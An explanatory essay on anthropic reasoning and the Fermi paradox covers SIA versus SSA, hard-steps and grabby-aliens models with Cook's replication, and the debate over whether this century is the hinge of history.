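Most late-filter hypotheses involve few expansions, but SIA can also favor a universe with many. Kipping applied SIA to the model of spreading fronts, in which expansions arise in galaxies at a rate λ and fill a share 1 − exp(−kλ) of the universe. The constant *k* depends on how fast the fronts move and when they could begin.

Kipping assumes that the rate at which observers like us arise is proportional to λ, because a universe that often produces civilizations will also often produce expanding ones. But observers can arise only in the part that is still empty, so their number is proportional to

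λ exp(−kλ)

When λ is small, there are few observers because civilizations hardly ever arise. When it is large, there are few because almost nowhere is left for them. The number is highest at kλ = 1, where the universe is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, full. The peak is broad:

| Share of the universe filled | Weight under SIA, compared with the peak |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 63% | 100% |
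| 90% | 63% |
| 99% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

The weight is greatest at a filled share of 63%, but that doesn't mean we should predict 63%. If we begin by treating every factor of ten in λ as equally likely, over a range that goes low enough, these weights make every filled share equally likely. We should then think there is a 10% chance that less than a tenth of the universe is full, and the same chance that more than nine-tenths is. Under SSA, our living in an empty region would hardly change our starting beliefs, which would put most of the probability on universes that are almost empty or almost completely full.

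These weights don't include the fact that we see no expansions in the sky. We can add it using Olson and Ord's formula for visible expansions. If astronomers would have recognized every visible expansion, the peak moves to kλ = (v/c)³, where *v* is the speed of the fronts. The most favored universe is then about 52% full for fronts at 0.9c, but only 0.1% full for fronts at 0.1c, because we would have seen a taken-over region in a fuller one.

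Kipping also argues that SIA gives some support to the idea that such fronts exist. Without them, SIA would lead us to expect a universe crowded with civilizations, which seems to conflict with the silence. Something must therefore be limiting the number of observers, though Kipping accepts that it could be something other than fronts. The conflict is also milder than it seems, because our searches would have missed most civilizations that don't expand. Kipping's result relies on a fixed ratio between civilizations and expansions. If that ratio can vary, SIA favors universes with more civilizations for each expansion, which again implies Grace's late filter.

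### Who would already be there?

Lukas Finnveden (2019) worked out what SIA would mean for our own expansion in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*. He began with much the same wide uncertainty about the origin of life as Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who drew no conclusion from our existence. He then multiplied the probability of each hypothesis by the chance that nobody would have reached the Milky Way by now under that hypothesis, and by the number of civilizations like ours it implies.

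The two adjustments have opposite effects. Making civilizations ten times as common multiplies the SIA weight by ten, but the chance of having had no visitors falls exponentially with the number we would expect, which outweighs the SIA increase once we would expect even a few. Together, the adjustments give a fairly narrow range of estimates, in which civilizations are nearly as common as they can be without one having already reached us.

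Finnveden then simulated expansion at 80% of the speed of light. On average, other civilizations would have taken about 95% of the reachable universe before anyone from Earth got there. If we had not expanded, they would eventually have taken around two-thirds of the remaining 5%. By contrast, Sandberg and colleagues gave an 85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe if nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy. Most of the difference comes from how the two studies treat our existence.

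Finnveden set aside hypotheses in which almost no civilization can ever spread to other galaxies, although he recognized that SIA strongly favors them. His figures therefore describe the universe we should expect to find if such expansion is feasible, without estimating how likely that is.

### How much depends on the rule

An analysis from October 2026 lets us compare the rules within one model. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote *Where is everybody?* (2026) for the business professor Ethan Mollick. It shares its title with the 1985 report on Fermi's lunch. Claude simulated two million universes, drawing unknowns such as the number of habitable planets from wide ranges, and kept those that fit the timing of life on Earth, the absence of visible settlers and of galaxies with captured starlight, and 60 years of radio searches without a detection.

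If we don't treat our existence as evidence of how common civilizations are, there is a 73% chance that no other civilization has ever arisen in the Milky Way and that none is on its way here from another galaxy. There is a 16% chance that others arose here but did not keep spreading, and an 11% chance that at least one civilization did spread.

If we reason as if we were one person picked at random from all civilizations, the chance that we are alone falls to 54%, the chance that others arose but stayed at home rises to 45%, and the chance that any have spread is about 1%. SSA with a broad reference class generally makes widespread expansion less likely, because if civilizations spread widely, most people would belong to one that had, and we don't.

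The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives each possible universe more weight the more civilizations at our stage it contains. Under this assumption, the chance that we are alone drops below 1%.

The choice of rule affects the result more than everything astronomers have observed. Before Claude used any evidence, the chance that we are alone was 47%. All the searches and the record of life on Earth together multiplied the odds of that by about three. Moving from the view that our existence is not evidence to the SIA-like rule divides them by more than 250. Claude also reran the analysis 400 times with the other assumptions varied at random, and 90% of the results fell between 26% and 78%.

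Published models are therefore hard to compare unless we know which rule each one uses. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* notes that Olson and Ord used SIA, while Hanson and colleagues implicitly used SSA in their model of expanding civilizations. The paper runs one model under both rules and under a third, decision-based approach.

### Doing without either rule

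The statistician Radford Neal avoids both rules. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), he proposes that you use everything you know, including all your memories, but only as the fact that somebody with those memories exists, without treating yourself as a random sample of anything.

In the example of the two worlds, this gives nearly the same answer as SIA. The chance that any one civilization contains a person with exactly your memories is tiny, so a world with a thousand civilizations is almost exactly a thousand times as likely to contain such a person. But if the universe is so large that such a person is practically certain to exist on either hypothesis, the ratio returns to 1 to 1. So the answer depends on how big the universe is, which we may never find out.

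Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory replaces the question of what to believe with the question of what to do. Suppose the machine that creates one person on tails and two on heads offers everyone it creates a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. People in the same position will all make the same decision, so each should consider what happens if everyone buys. At a price of *x* dollars, the total gain is 2(1 − x) on heads and −x on tails. Two people can agree about every fact and probability but should still accept different prices if they have different goals. Someone who wants the largest total gain should pay up to 67 cents, as if SIA were true, while someone who cares about the average gain per person should pay only up to 50 cents, as if the chance of heads were one half.

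Finnveden prefers this approach to SIA, and his calculations apply to both if we care about total value. But the two can differ, as in an example from a comment on his post, which compares a theory in which life is certain on Earth and absent elsewhere with one in which every planet has a 50% chance of life. SIA favors the first by 2 to 1, because it makes people on Earth twice as likely. Someone using Armstrong's theory to maximize total value would give far more weight to the second, because it has many more beings who reason as we do, even if they evolved differently.

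Grace's argument also matters much less when we are deciding what to do. With a late filter, 100,000 times as many civilizations are in our position than with an early one, and they all make the same decision we do. But each has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of going on to expand. If nearly everything we could affect depends on that expansion, the two factors cancel, and we should plan as though early and late filters were as likely as they seemed before we took our own existence into account.

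## Did humans arrive unusually early in the history of the universe?

The fact that nobody took our planet is evidence, and the date at which we live may be too. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but the smallest stars will shine for trillions of years, so most of the time in which planets could have inhabitants is still to come. If civilizations usually take a very long time to evolve, nearly all of them should arise later than we did.

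### Carter's hard steps

In 1983, Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of 10 billion years. Nuclear physics determines how long the Sun lasts and biology determines how fast evolution works, so there is no obvious reason for the two times to be so close. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) recounts his reasoning. If evolution usually took far less than 10 billion years to produce intelligent observers, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually took about 10 billion, the match would be a coincidence. Carter favored a third possibility, that it usually takes far longer than a Sun-like star lasts. Time would then run out on almost every planet before observers evolved. They would exist only where evolution was unusually fast, and even there it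 would probably have used up much of the available time.

Evolution could be this slow if it had to pass through one or more hard steps. A step is hard, in the words of Carter's later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), if it is "against the odds within the allowed time". Suppose that a planet stays habitable for a time T and that there are *n* hard steps, which take a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ on average, all much longer than T. The chance of completing them all in order is then about

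P = Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

For example, if two steps take 50 billion and 500 billion years on average, a planet that is habitable for 5.5 billion years has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of completing both. Doubling the habitable time makes completing every step four times as likely if there are two steps, and 64 times as likely if there are six.

On the few planets that succeed, the harder step takes no longer on average than the easier one. The completion times behave like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length T. They cut the line into n + 1 pieces with the same average length, and the last piece is the time left after intelligence appears. So a successful planet has on average

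T / (n + 1)

of its habitable period still to come, however hard the steps were.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) points out that cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953, with cells in place of planets and mutations in place of hard steps. A cell typically needs six or seven mutations to become cancerous, and each would usually take much longer than a lifetime. But a person has about 30 trillion cells, so about 40% of people still get cancer.

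### How many steps did the Earth need?

Carter first assumed that life on Earth would last as long as the Sun, which means about half the time is still left and suggests one step, or two at most. Later models predict that a brightening Sun will kill off at least the land plants in 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. If the Earth has about 1 billion years left out of 5.5 billion, then n + 1 is about 5.5, which suggests four or five steps. If it has 1.9 billion years left out of 6.4 billion, the estimate is between two and three steps.

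One planet's remaining time is weak evidence about the number of steps. If there are *n* steps and a share *x* of the habitable period is left, the probability density for that result is n(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹. For *x* = 0.2, this is 1 with one step, about 2 with four or five, and about 1.3 with ten, so the evidence favors four or five steps over one by only about 2 to 1.

As a second clue, Hanson and colleagues note that life began about 0.4 billion years after the Earth became habitable. If that gap is also typical, there were about 12 steps. They settle on six as a cautious middle value and consider anything from three to 12 plausible.

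Mills and colleagues surveyed the steps that other writers have proposed. The most popular are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between these events average 0.84 billion years and differ by at most a factor of two or three. The model predicts only that the gaps have the same average. On any one planet, chance should make them vary by nearly as much as that average, so the even spacing on Earth, which people often cite as support for the model, is if anything more regular than we should expect.

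### Why we look early

About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, and the average star will last more than five trillion years, according to the model's website, Grabby Aliens. If planets around small stars can stay habitable for that long, hard steps make them far more likely to produce a civilization than shorter-lived planets. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce one, provided the steps remain hard over the longer period.

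To estimate how early we are, Hanson and colleagues add up the contributions from stars born at every earlier time *b*. The rate at which civilizations appear at time *t* is proportional to

∫ ϱ(b) × (t − b)ⁿ⁻¹ × S(t − b) db

Here ϱ(b) is the rate at which suitable stars form, the middle term is the growing chance that a planet of age t − b completes its last step, and S is the share of planets still habitable at that age. The calculation leaves out any effect that one civilization has on another. It gives these results:

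| Hard steps | Longest time any planet stays habitable | Civilizations that would have appeared by now |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 billion years | At most 10.6% |
| 3 | 15 billion years | Less than 10% |
| 2 | 20 billion years | Less than 8.4%, or 12.4% if larger stars are better homes |
| Any number | More than a trillion years | Less than 1%, if small stars are as good as large ones |

According to the paper's abstract, more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and planets last less than 50 billion years. This is too strong, because the first row shows that up to a tenth of civilizations could have appeared by now, even with six steps, if no planet lasted more than 10 billion years. Being in the earliest tenth would be mildly surprising, but being in the earliest hundredth or thousandth would need an explanation. Whether we are that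 early depends mostly on whether planets can stay habitable for much longer than the Earth.

### A deadline for newcomers

Hanson and colleagues propose that expanding civilizations, which they call "grabby", will soon fill the universe. If nothing new can evolve where they go, a civilization like ours can arise only before they arrive. Their expansion would prevent the later civilizations that would have made us early by comparison, without affecting when we arose.

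In the model, expanding civilizations start at random places. In a region that nobody has reached, the chance that one has started by time *t* grows as (t/k)ⁿ. Each spreads at the same speed *s* until it meets another, and visibly changes the space it occupies. The model therefore has three parameters:

- The power *n* comes from the history of life on Earth, with six as the middle value.
- The time scale *k* determines how common expansions are. Hanson and colleagues fit it by assuming that our date is a random draw from the dates at which expanding civilizations begin.
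- The speed *s* comes from the empty sky, which counts heavily against fronts slower than about a third of the speed of light.

The second assumption may seem strange, since we might never expand. Hanson and colleagues compare it to landing on an unfamiliar planet and judging its gravity from how high you think you could jump, which is informative even if you never jump. But the assumption also makes the model treat our date as typical from the start. Its results therefore describe the universe if the deadline explanation is right, and aren't further evidence that it is.

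The researchers then simulated the universe by scattering 100 million possible starting points for expanding civilizations through space and time and removing every one that an earlier expansion would have reached. They estimate that expanding civilizations now control 40 to 50% of the universe and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the density of galaxies they use, this puts neighboring starting points roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light-years apart. If our descendants expand, they should meet another such civilization in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

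Two of their scenarios show how much the parameters matter:

| | 6 steps, half the speed of light | 12 steps, three-quarters of the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| When the middle half of expansions begin | 15.3 to 21.2 billion years after the Big Bang | 13.5 to 16.0 billion years after the Big Bang |
| Wait before the middle half meet a neighbor | 490 million to 2.2 billion years | 190 to 880 million years |

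In the slower scenario, more than three-quarters of expanding civilizations could already see a neighbor when they began. We can't see one, which makes faster expansion more likely. Not seeing one also suggests that we came before most of the others, and so that our date is somewhat early even given the deadline.

Quiet civilizations, which never expand, could be much more common than expanding ones, but we should expect to find one only if the ratio is extremely high. With six steps and fronts near the speed of light, the ratio must exceed 10,000 to 1 before we should expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our Galaxy. To expect one that is active now, it must exceed 10 million to 1, even if quiet civilizations last a million years each. The astronomer Avi Loeb took the first figure to mean that our own chance of expanding is below 1 in 10,000. Hanson replied in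 *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, on Overcoming Bias, that this holds only if there have been others in the Galaxy. If we are the first here, quiet civilizations may be less common and our chances of expanding much better.

Loeb also objected that travel near the speed of light would need unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Hanson answered that he had inferred the high speed from the empty sky, and that civilizations millions of years ahead of us may have solved such problems. But this inference holds only if expanding civilizations are common. If nothing can travel that fast, the empty sky is evidence that such civilizations are rare.

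### Cook's replication

In 2022 Tristan Cook rebuilt the model for the Center on Long-Term Risk, adding unknowns such as the longest time a planet can stay habitable. In the simulated universe that best fits our situation, there are five hard steps averaging 75 billion years each, and about one in 40 civilizations at our stage goes on to expand. Expanding civilizations already hold about 22% of the observable universe, and we would probably have to wait about 1.5 billion years to see one. This mostly resembles Hanson's picture, but planets around red dwarfs, the smallest stars, are uninhabitable in Cook's universe, so it lacks the long-lived planets that made our arrival look so early.

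A universe can fit the evidence well and still be improbable if few of the universes we considered possible beforehand resemble it. Under the self-indication assumption, Cook found it almost certain that we will share the part of the universe we could reach with many other expanding civilizations. Under the self-sampling assumption, which Hanson and colleagues use implicitly, Cook found about an 85% chance that we won't share it with any, and so did not reproduce their main conclusion.

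Cook thinks this is because they compare us with two different groups. To estimate the number of hard steps, they ask whether the Earth's remaining time is typical for planets that last about as long as ours. To show that we are early, they compare us with civilizations on all planets, including those that last for trillions of years. Using only the first group makes several hard steps plausible, but we are then no longer especially early, because stars will largely stop forming and short-lived planets will run out. If we use only the second group, finding ourselves on a short-lived planet is strong evidence that there are few hard steps or that long-lived planets are uninhabitable.

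In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that this repeats the paper's own point that, without a deadline, one has to accept either few steps or short-lived planets. He also objected to Cook's starting assumptions. Cook's main analysis gave the longest habitable time a median of about 10 billion years, whereas Hanson puts the median planet's lifetime at 5,000 billion years. When Cook tried a median of 500 billion years, about 60% of the final probability still went to universes with less than one expanding civilization in a volume the size of the observable universe. That is too few to impose a deadline, so Hanson argued that one can learn little from these results about how well a deadline would work.

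Cook responded with a simplified model in which the deadline applies, and found that it helps only a little. Suppose that planets became habitable when the universe was 5 billion years old and that the deadline falls at 20 billion. A planet around a small star has up to 15 billion years to complete the steps, while one like the Earth has about 5 billion. With six steps, the planet around the small star is 3⁶, or 729, times as likely to succeed. If the deadline comes within the next billion years, the advantage is still about 2⁶, or 64. A deadline can therefore explain why we live at this date, but it is still unlikely that we would orbit a star as short-lived as the Sun.

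### Were the steps hard?

Mills and colleagues, who include geobiologists and astronomers, question whether human evolution required any hard steps. The main evidence that a step was improbable is that it seems to have happened only once, but they give several reasons why an easy step might also look unique.

Some evolutionary steps may look unique because the evidence of other attempts has vanished. Plants and algae descend from a cell that captured a photosynthesizing bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had evolved and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known. Success can also prevent later attempts. The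 first organisms to release oxygen may have taken over the available space before rivals could evolve, and the oxygen they produced destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

Carter found it hard to think of a reason why our arrival would be greatly delayed if evolution were quick. Mills and colleagues suggest that a lack of oxygen caused the delay. The air held almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, so complex cells, which need a little, could hardly have evolved in the first half of the Earth's history. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's level to live permanently anywhere, and open fires need about 88%. Oxygen has stayed near its present level only for about the past 400 million years, or the last 9% of the Earth's history. On this view, humans appeared late because the Earth only recently became fit for them, and they evolved fairly soon after it did.

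This raises the question of why oxygen took a few billion years to build up, instead of a few hundred million or a few hundred billion. When Kipping suggested that intelligence might be almost inevitable on a planet like ours, Hanson similarly objected that this leaves the match with the Sun's lifetime as a coincidence, which hard steps explain well. But the coincidence is not very large. If the delay on a planet could be anything from 100 million to 5.5 billion years, with each doubling equally likely, the chance that it ends in the second half of the habitable period is about 17%. With four hard steps, the chance of finishing in the second half is about 94%. The timing therefore favors hard steps by a factor of between 5 and 6, which strong biological evidence could outweigh.

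Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the model, and they allow that the rise of oxygen might itself have been unlikely, which would replace biological hard steps with geological ones. But if the steps were easy and the delays are similar elsewhere, planets that last for trillions of years have no great advantage. Most civilizations would arise a few billion years after their planets formed, and we would not be particularly early. Most of the Great Filter would then probably lie ahead of us, which Hanson considers very bad news about our future.

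Expanding civilizations could still be common without hard steps, as in Kipping's later model of spreading fronts.

### Can small stars have inhabitants?

Three years after the paper by Hanson and colleagues, Kipping argued in a video that our early arrival has an easier explanation, that planets around red dwarfs never produce creatures like us. A red dwarf is so dim that a planet has to orbit close to it to have liquid water. At that distance, one side of the planet may always face the star, flares may strip away the atmosphere, and a runaway greenhouse may boil off the oceans. If such planets are uninhabitable, the trillions of years that their stars will last are irrelevant to whether we arrived early.

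*Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) notes that if there are hard steps, we are unlikely to find ourselves around a yellow star like the Sun unless planets with one side always facing their star are uninhabitable. Only about one star in 20 is as short-lived as the Sun, so if all stars were equally good homes for life, our being here would be a 1 in 20 coincidence, even ignoring the extra time that small stars provide. A deadline would not explain that coincidence.

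Hanson and colleagues reply that these problems rule out small stars only if intelligent life has to evolve much as it did on Earth. Many planets seem to be covered by deep oceans, where flares and a permanent day side would matter much less. The researchers also found that humans still looked early in most cases when they made a star's chance of having suitable planets proportional to the cube of its mass, so that a star half as heavy had an eighth of the chance. Removing the puzzle requires excluding small stars almost entirely.

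Their test changed how many small stars have suitable planets, but not how fast life evolves there. Hanson accepts that planets around small stars have a smaller share of the energy available to living things. If each of six hard steps went half as fast on these planets, the chance of completing them all would fall by a factor of 64, which would cancel the gain from doubling the available time. If each went a tenth as fast, the chance would fall by a factor of a million. A modest difference in how fast life evolves could therefore cancel much of the advantage of a long-lived star.

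Even if we exclude red dwarfs, our date might still be early, because orange dwarfs, which are somewhat smaller than the Sun, last 15 to 30 billion years. With two or three steps, we might be in roughly the earliest tenth of civilizations, and with more steps we would be earlier still. If orange dwarfs are also poorly suited to life, the result is close to the first row of the table of arrival dates, and our date favors a deadline by about 10 to 1 at most. If planets can stay habitable for trillions of years, it favors a deadline by perhaps thousands to 1.

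### What our date would mean

If the deadline explanation is right, other civilizations have already gone through transitions and taken over nearly half the universe, but the light from those regions has not reached us. Expanding civilizations would still be rare, at most about one per 100,000 galaxies, so we could easily be the first in the Milky Way, though not in the universe. We would also be early only compared with a universe in which nobody expands. In the actual universe, new civilizations could keep arising in the remaining gaps for a few billion years, and then no more would appear.

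A deadline may not be needed to explain the silence and our date. If small stars are uninhabitable and the steps were hard, civilizations may be so rare that no others have arisen close enough for us to see, and our date is not very surprising. The case for hidden expansions would then need other support, such as the self-indication assumption.

Astronomers may be able to test some of these ideas without finding a civilization. Moore (2022), in a review of *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* published under the same title, suggests that if we arrived early, many planets should have life that has completed only some of the steps. This would not follow if the origin of life was itself one of the hardest steps. Mills and colleagues propose studying the atmospheres of rocky planets of different ages. If the steps up to photosynthesis were easy and oxygen usually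 builds up on its own, most older Earth-like planets should have oxygen-rich air. If the origin of life was hard, any signs of life should be rare. Finding oxygen produced by life on planets around red dwarfs would count against Kipping's explanation and make our early date harder to dismiss.

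## If nobody came before us, is this the decisive period of history?

If no other civilization has spread through our part of the universe, that region's future may depend on what our descendants do. That would make humanity important, but our own time would be pivotal only if people determine much of that future now rather than thousands of years from now.

In 1984, Parfit wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he gave as reasons that the world had never changed so fast and that people would soon have the power to transform themselves and their successors. MacAskill quotes both passages, along with a June 2015 talk at the Oxford Union in which Parfit said it now seemed fairly likely that there are no intelligent beings anywhere else in the observable universe. If so, Parfit said, we may live in "the most critical part of the history of the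 universe", because only we could start a galaxy-wide civilization that lasts for billions of years, and we could ruin that chance.

Human extinction would matter more if we are alone, because the Galaxy would stay empty instead of being settled by others. In Finnveden's simulations, where we are not alone, other civilizations would eventually take about two-thirds of the space we would have settled, so our extinction would leave only about a third of it unused.

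In Parfit's argument, our period is critical because humanity is in danger, not because we see no sign of earlier civilizations. He expected things to become less critical once people had spread to other planets, where a single disaster could no longer kill everyone. A civilization that was alone but safe could take a million years to decide what to do with the Galaxy, and no century in that time would have to matter more than another.

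### A century or a thousand centuries

Karnofsky thinks that AI could make productivity explode by 2100, that spacecraft could then spread through the Galaxy, and that whoever ran the expansion might lock in its values for billions of years. He long doubted this, mainly because it would put us in such an extraordinary position. He now argues that every other view of our position is "wild" too.

He would find two situations ordinary. In one, we live in a Galaxy full of settled planets and know from our history books that our time is not special. In the other, space travel and computers seem forever out of reach. We are in neither, since expansion looks feasible and the Galaxy looks empty.

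Someone more conservative might expect the expansion to take another 100,000 years, while many civilizations rise and fall. That delay is too short to see on Karnofsky's timeline of the Galaxy. If a chart 1,500 pixels wide covered 15 billion years, the delay would take up a hundredth of a pixel. The conservative therefore also has to believe that we live at the very start of the Galaxy's settlement. A skeptic can avoid this conclusion by denying that the expansion will ever happen. Karnofsky thinks the various reasons it might not happen have a combined probability of more than 50%, but that ruling it out would take extraordinary confidence about technology, extinction or what people will choose to do.

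Karnofsky calls both views "wild" here, but for different faults. The conservative believes that we have an improbable place in history, while the skeptic is too sure about the future. Someone who gives expansion a 20% chance is not overconfident, and has to give only a 20% chance to our having that improbable place. His reply still works against anyone who dismisses the whole subject because our position would be too special.

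On the same timeline, we would see an empty Galaxy whether our expansion were 100 years away or 100,000, so the silence is not evidence that it will begin this century rather than later. Someone who knew only that expansion will begin at some point in the next 100,000 years should put the chance that it begins this century at 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky accepts that the conservative view lacks the same urgency for our generation. His case for this century depends on separate arguments about AI.

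### Two ways for a period to be decisive

MacAskill describes two ways a period could decide nearly everything. The first is what Carl Sagan called the "time of perils", which begins when a species becomes able to destroy itself and ends when it has grown wise enough, or spread far enough, to be safe. In the second, people invent a technology that lets whoever controls it preserve their values indefinitely. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expect that technology to be an AI that improves itself, perhaps within days or weeks, until it surpasses all of humanity combined. Its goals, or those of the people who control it, would then determine what happens to everything within reach.

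The time of perils can be decisive only if the danger passes. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, with almost two-thirds of it coming from AI. If the risk stayed at one in six every century, humanity would have only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of lasting another 50 centuries, and there would be little future for us to decide. People must also be able to reduce the danger, because otherwise this century could be important without anyone in it having a choice.

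### MacAskill's case against

MacAskill tests a precise version of the claim, that we are among the very most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He measures influence by how much good someone at a given time could expect to do by spending a fixed amount of resources directly rather than investing them. He chose this measure because it helps decide whether to give money away now or save it. At a return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so an altruist who expects a more influential time later has a good reason to wait.

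A pivotal time need not be influential in this sense. In MacAskill's example, a hunter-gatherer lived at a pivotal time because they had a chance to shape the entire human future. They had little influence because they could not have known this, and so could not have aimed at that effect.

His main argument is about the prior. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. With a billion people per century, that makes ten thousand trillion people. If humans settle just 0.1% of the Galaxy's stars with as many people around each, there will be about a trillion trillion. Under the self-sampling assumption, the chance of being among the million most influential of them is

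10⁶ / 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸

or one in a million trillion. MacAskill compares this to dealing three royal flushes in a row.

Evidence can overcome a tiny prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet we believe it when we see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect nobody shuffled them, because that would make the result likely. MacAskill finds the belief that we live at the hinge of history similarly "fishy", because faulty reasoning would also explain why we hold it. Suppose the claim has a prior of 1 in 100 million, and one person in 1,000 would wrongly come to believe it. Then about 100,000 people would believe it mistakenly for each person who believed it correctly.

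People have wrongly believed before that they were living in the decisive period of history. More than 2,000 years ago, the Chinese philosopher Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals, telling him, "This is the one moment in ten thousand ages." MacAskill points out that we see the importance of our own time more easily than that of the distant past or future. People who, like him, want the world to take extinction more seriously also have a motive to overstate the danger.

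MacAskill also argues by induction from the past. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that werewolves lived in Belgium, and could not have known how long the human future might be. Even people in 1970 had not heard of nuclear winter and could have done little about the risks of AI. People have become more influential as their knowledge and moral understanding have improved, and both should keep improving, so he expects the most influential people to live after us.

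This second argument is mostly about knowledge, so our time could still be pivotal even if the argument is right. People in 2200 may understand far better than we do how to shape the long-term future, but someone may already have settled it by then.

### Which prior?

Mogensen (2022) replies in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* that MacAskill has changed the question. Parfit thought our time critical because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version of the claim includes a vast future population, so if we knew it was true, we would know that extinction was not a threat and would have no urgent need to prevent it. Mogensen suggests saying instead that the *expected* future population is vast, which someone who fears extinction can accept.

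That changes the prior enormously. Let N be the number of people still to come, including those alive now, in millions. If we knew N, the chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/N. Since we don't, we have to average 1/N over all the possibilities, which gives

E(1/N), and not 1/E(N)

where E means the average weighted by probability. A small chance of a vast future makes E(N) enormous, but a small chance of a short future keeps E(1/N) from being tiny. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. In that case N is 7,700, so this possibility alone contributes

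0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 1/77,000

which is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

The calculation is correct, but nearly all of the higher figure comes from the possibility that humanity ends soon. In that case, we would be among the most influential people from now on because hardly anyone would come after us. The calculation gives no additional reason to think that people alive today will have been the most influential if civilization does fill the Galaxy. On Parfit's view this is not a defect, because a time when everything could be lost is critical whether or not it is lost.

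Mogensen also finds the argument from past trends unconvincing. It implies that we are more influential than everyone who came before us, which the self-sampling assumption also makes improbable. It is also odd that influence should grow with time, since earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse. Influence can grow only because MacAskill excludes whatever people achieve by investing, and he never says exactly what counts as investment. He counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending. Mogensen adds that if the good we could do by spending and by investing had always risen together, the trend would give us no reason to prefer saving.

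Ord rejects the idea that influence is equally likely to peak at any time. Extinction or a permanent lock-in of values can happen only once, and if it happens early, it prevents later centuries from being decisive. Suppose the chance of such an event is the same in every period, but we don't know what it is. After *n* periods without one, a standard statistical rule, based on what is called a Jeffreys prior, gives the chance that it happens in the next period as

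1 / (2n + 2)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance that this century is the decisive one is about 1 in 4,000. But Ord thinks it is better to count lives than years. By his estimate, about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century is more like a period that follows 20 others than one that follows 2,000. That raises the chance to about 1 in 40.

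| Claim | Prior probability | Evidence needed to raise it to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| We are among the million most influential of a trillion trillion people (MacAskill) | 1 in a million trillion | About 10¹⁷ to 1 |
| We are among the million most influential people from now on, with a 10% chance that this generation is the last (Mogensen) | At least 1 in 77,000 | At most 8,600 to 1 |
| A decisive event happens this century, counting centuries (Ord) | 1 in 4,000 | About 440 to 1 |
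| A decisive event happens this century, counting lives (Ord) | 1 in 40 | About 4 to 1 |

For comparison, MacAskill says that a well-run medical trial with a result at the usual threshold of significance gives evidence of about 3 to 1, and that statisticians call 100 to 1 "decisive". It is therefore easy to imagine evidence strong enough to overcome Ord's last prior, but nothing in ordinary science comes close to the strength needed to overcome MacAskill's.

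MacAskill objects that Ord's result depends on where we start counting. If we started with the industrial revolution, about two and a half centuries ago, the rule would give 1 in 7. The rule would also have led us to expect, with a probability of about 99%, that the decisive event would happen within the first 2,000 centuries. MacAskill also sees no reason to treat "most influential" differently from "funniest". By Ord's rule, the first human should have been 50% sure of being the funniest person who would ever live. This last objection is weaker than the others, because a funny person doesn't prevent the birth of a funnier one, while extinction prevents any later decisive event.

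The table also compares different claims. The first two rows are about influence, but a decisive event could happen this century without any of us having much influence over it. Ord's question is more relevant to whether our time is pivotal.

Much of the improbability in MacAskill's figure comes from how early we live rather than how influential we are. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If a trillion trillion people follow, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 10 trillion. Suppose that the million most influential people are all in that early group. The chance that a given member of the group is one of them is 1 in 100,000, and multiplying the two chances gives MacAskill's one in a million trillion. But if there is going to be a vast future, we already know that we are early in it. Only the 1 in 100,000 is still in question, provided the most influential people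 do live early.

MacAskill argues that the period when everyone lives on one planet may be unusually influential. Any group then controls an unusually large share of all resources, and anyone can reach almost anyone else at once, whereas messages between stars take years. He thinks this should make us much more inclined to place the hinge of history, its most influential time, in this period, though not in our own century specifically. People may stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years, and even if they spread across the asteroid belt, a message could cross their civilization in about an hour.

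### Do we only seem to live early?

Someone who can't believe that we are among the first members of a vast civilization could conclude that there will be no such civilization, as in the Doomsday argument. Or they could conclude that we live much later than we think, in a simulation. If our descendants could simulate conscious people, they might want to study their own origins, and the decisive century would be a popular subject. If they ran 1,000 simulations of it, each with as many people as the original, only one in 1,001 of the people who seemed to live in that century would really do so.

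Bostrom published a more general version, the simulation argument, in 2003. It concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations at our stage survive until they can run many such simulations, almost none of those that survive want to, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation.

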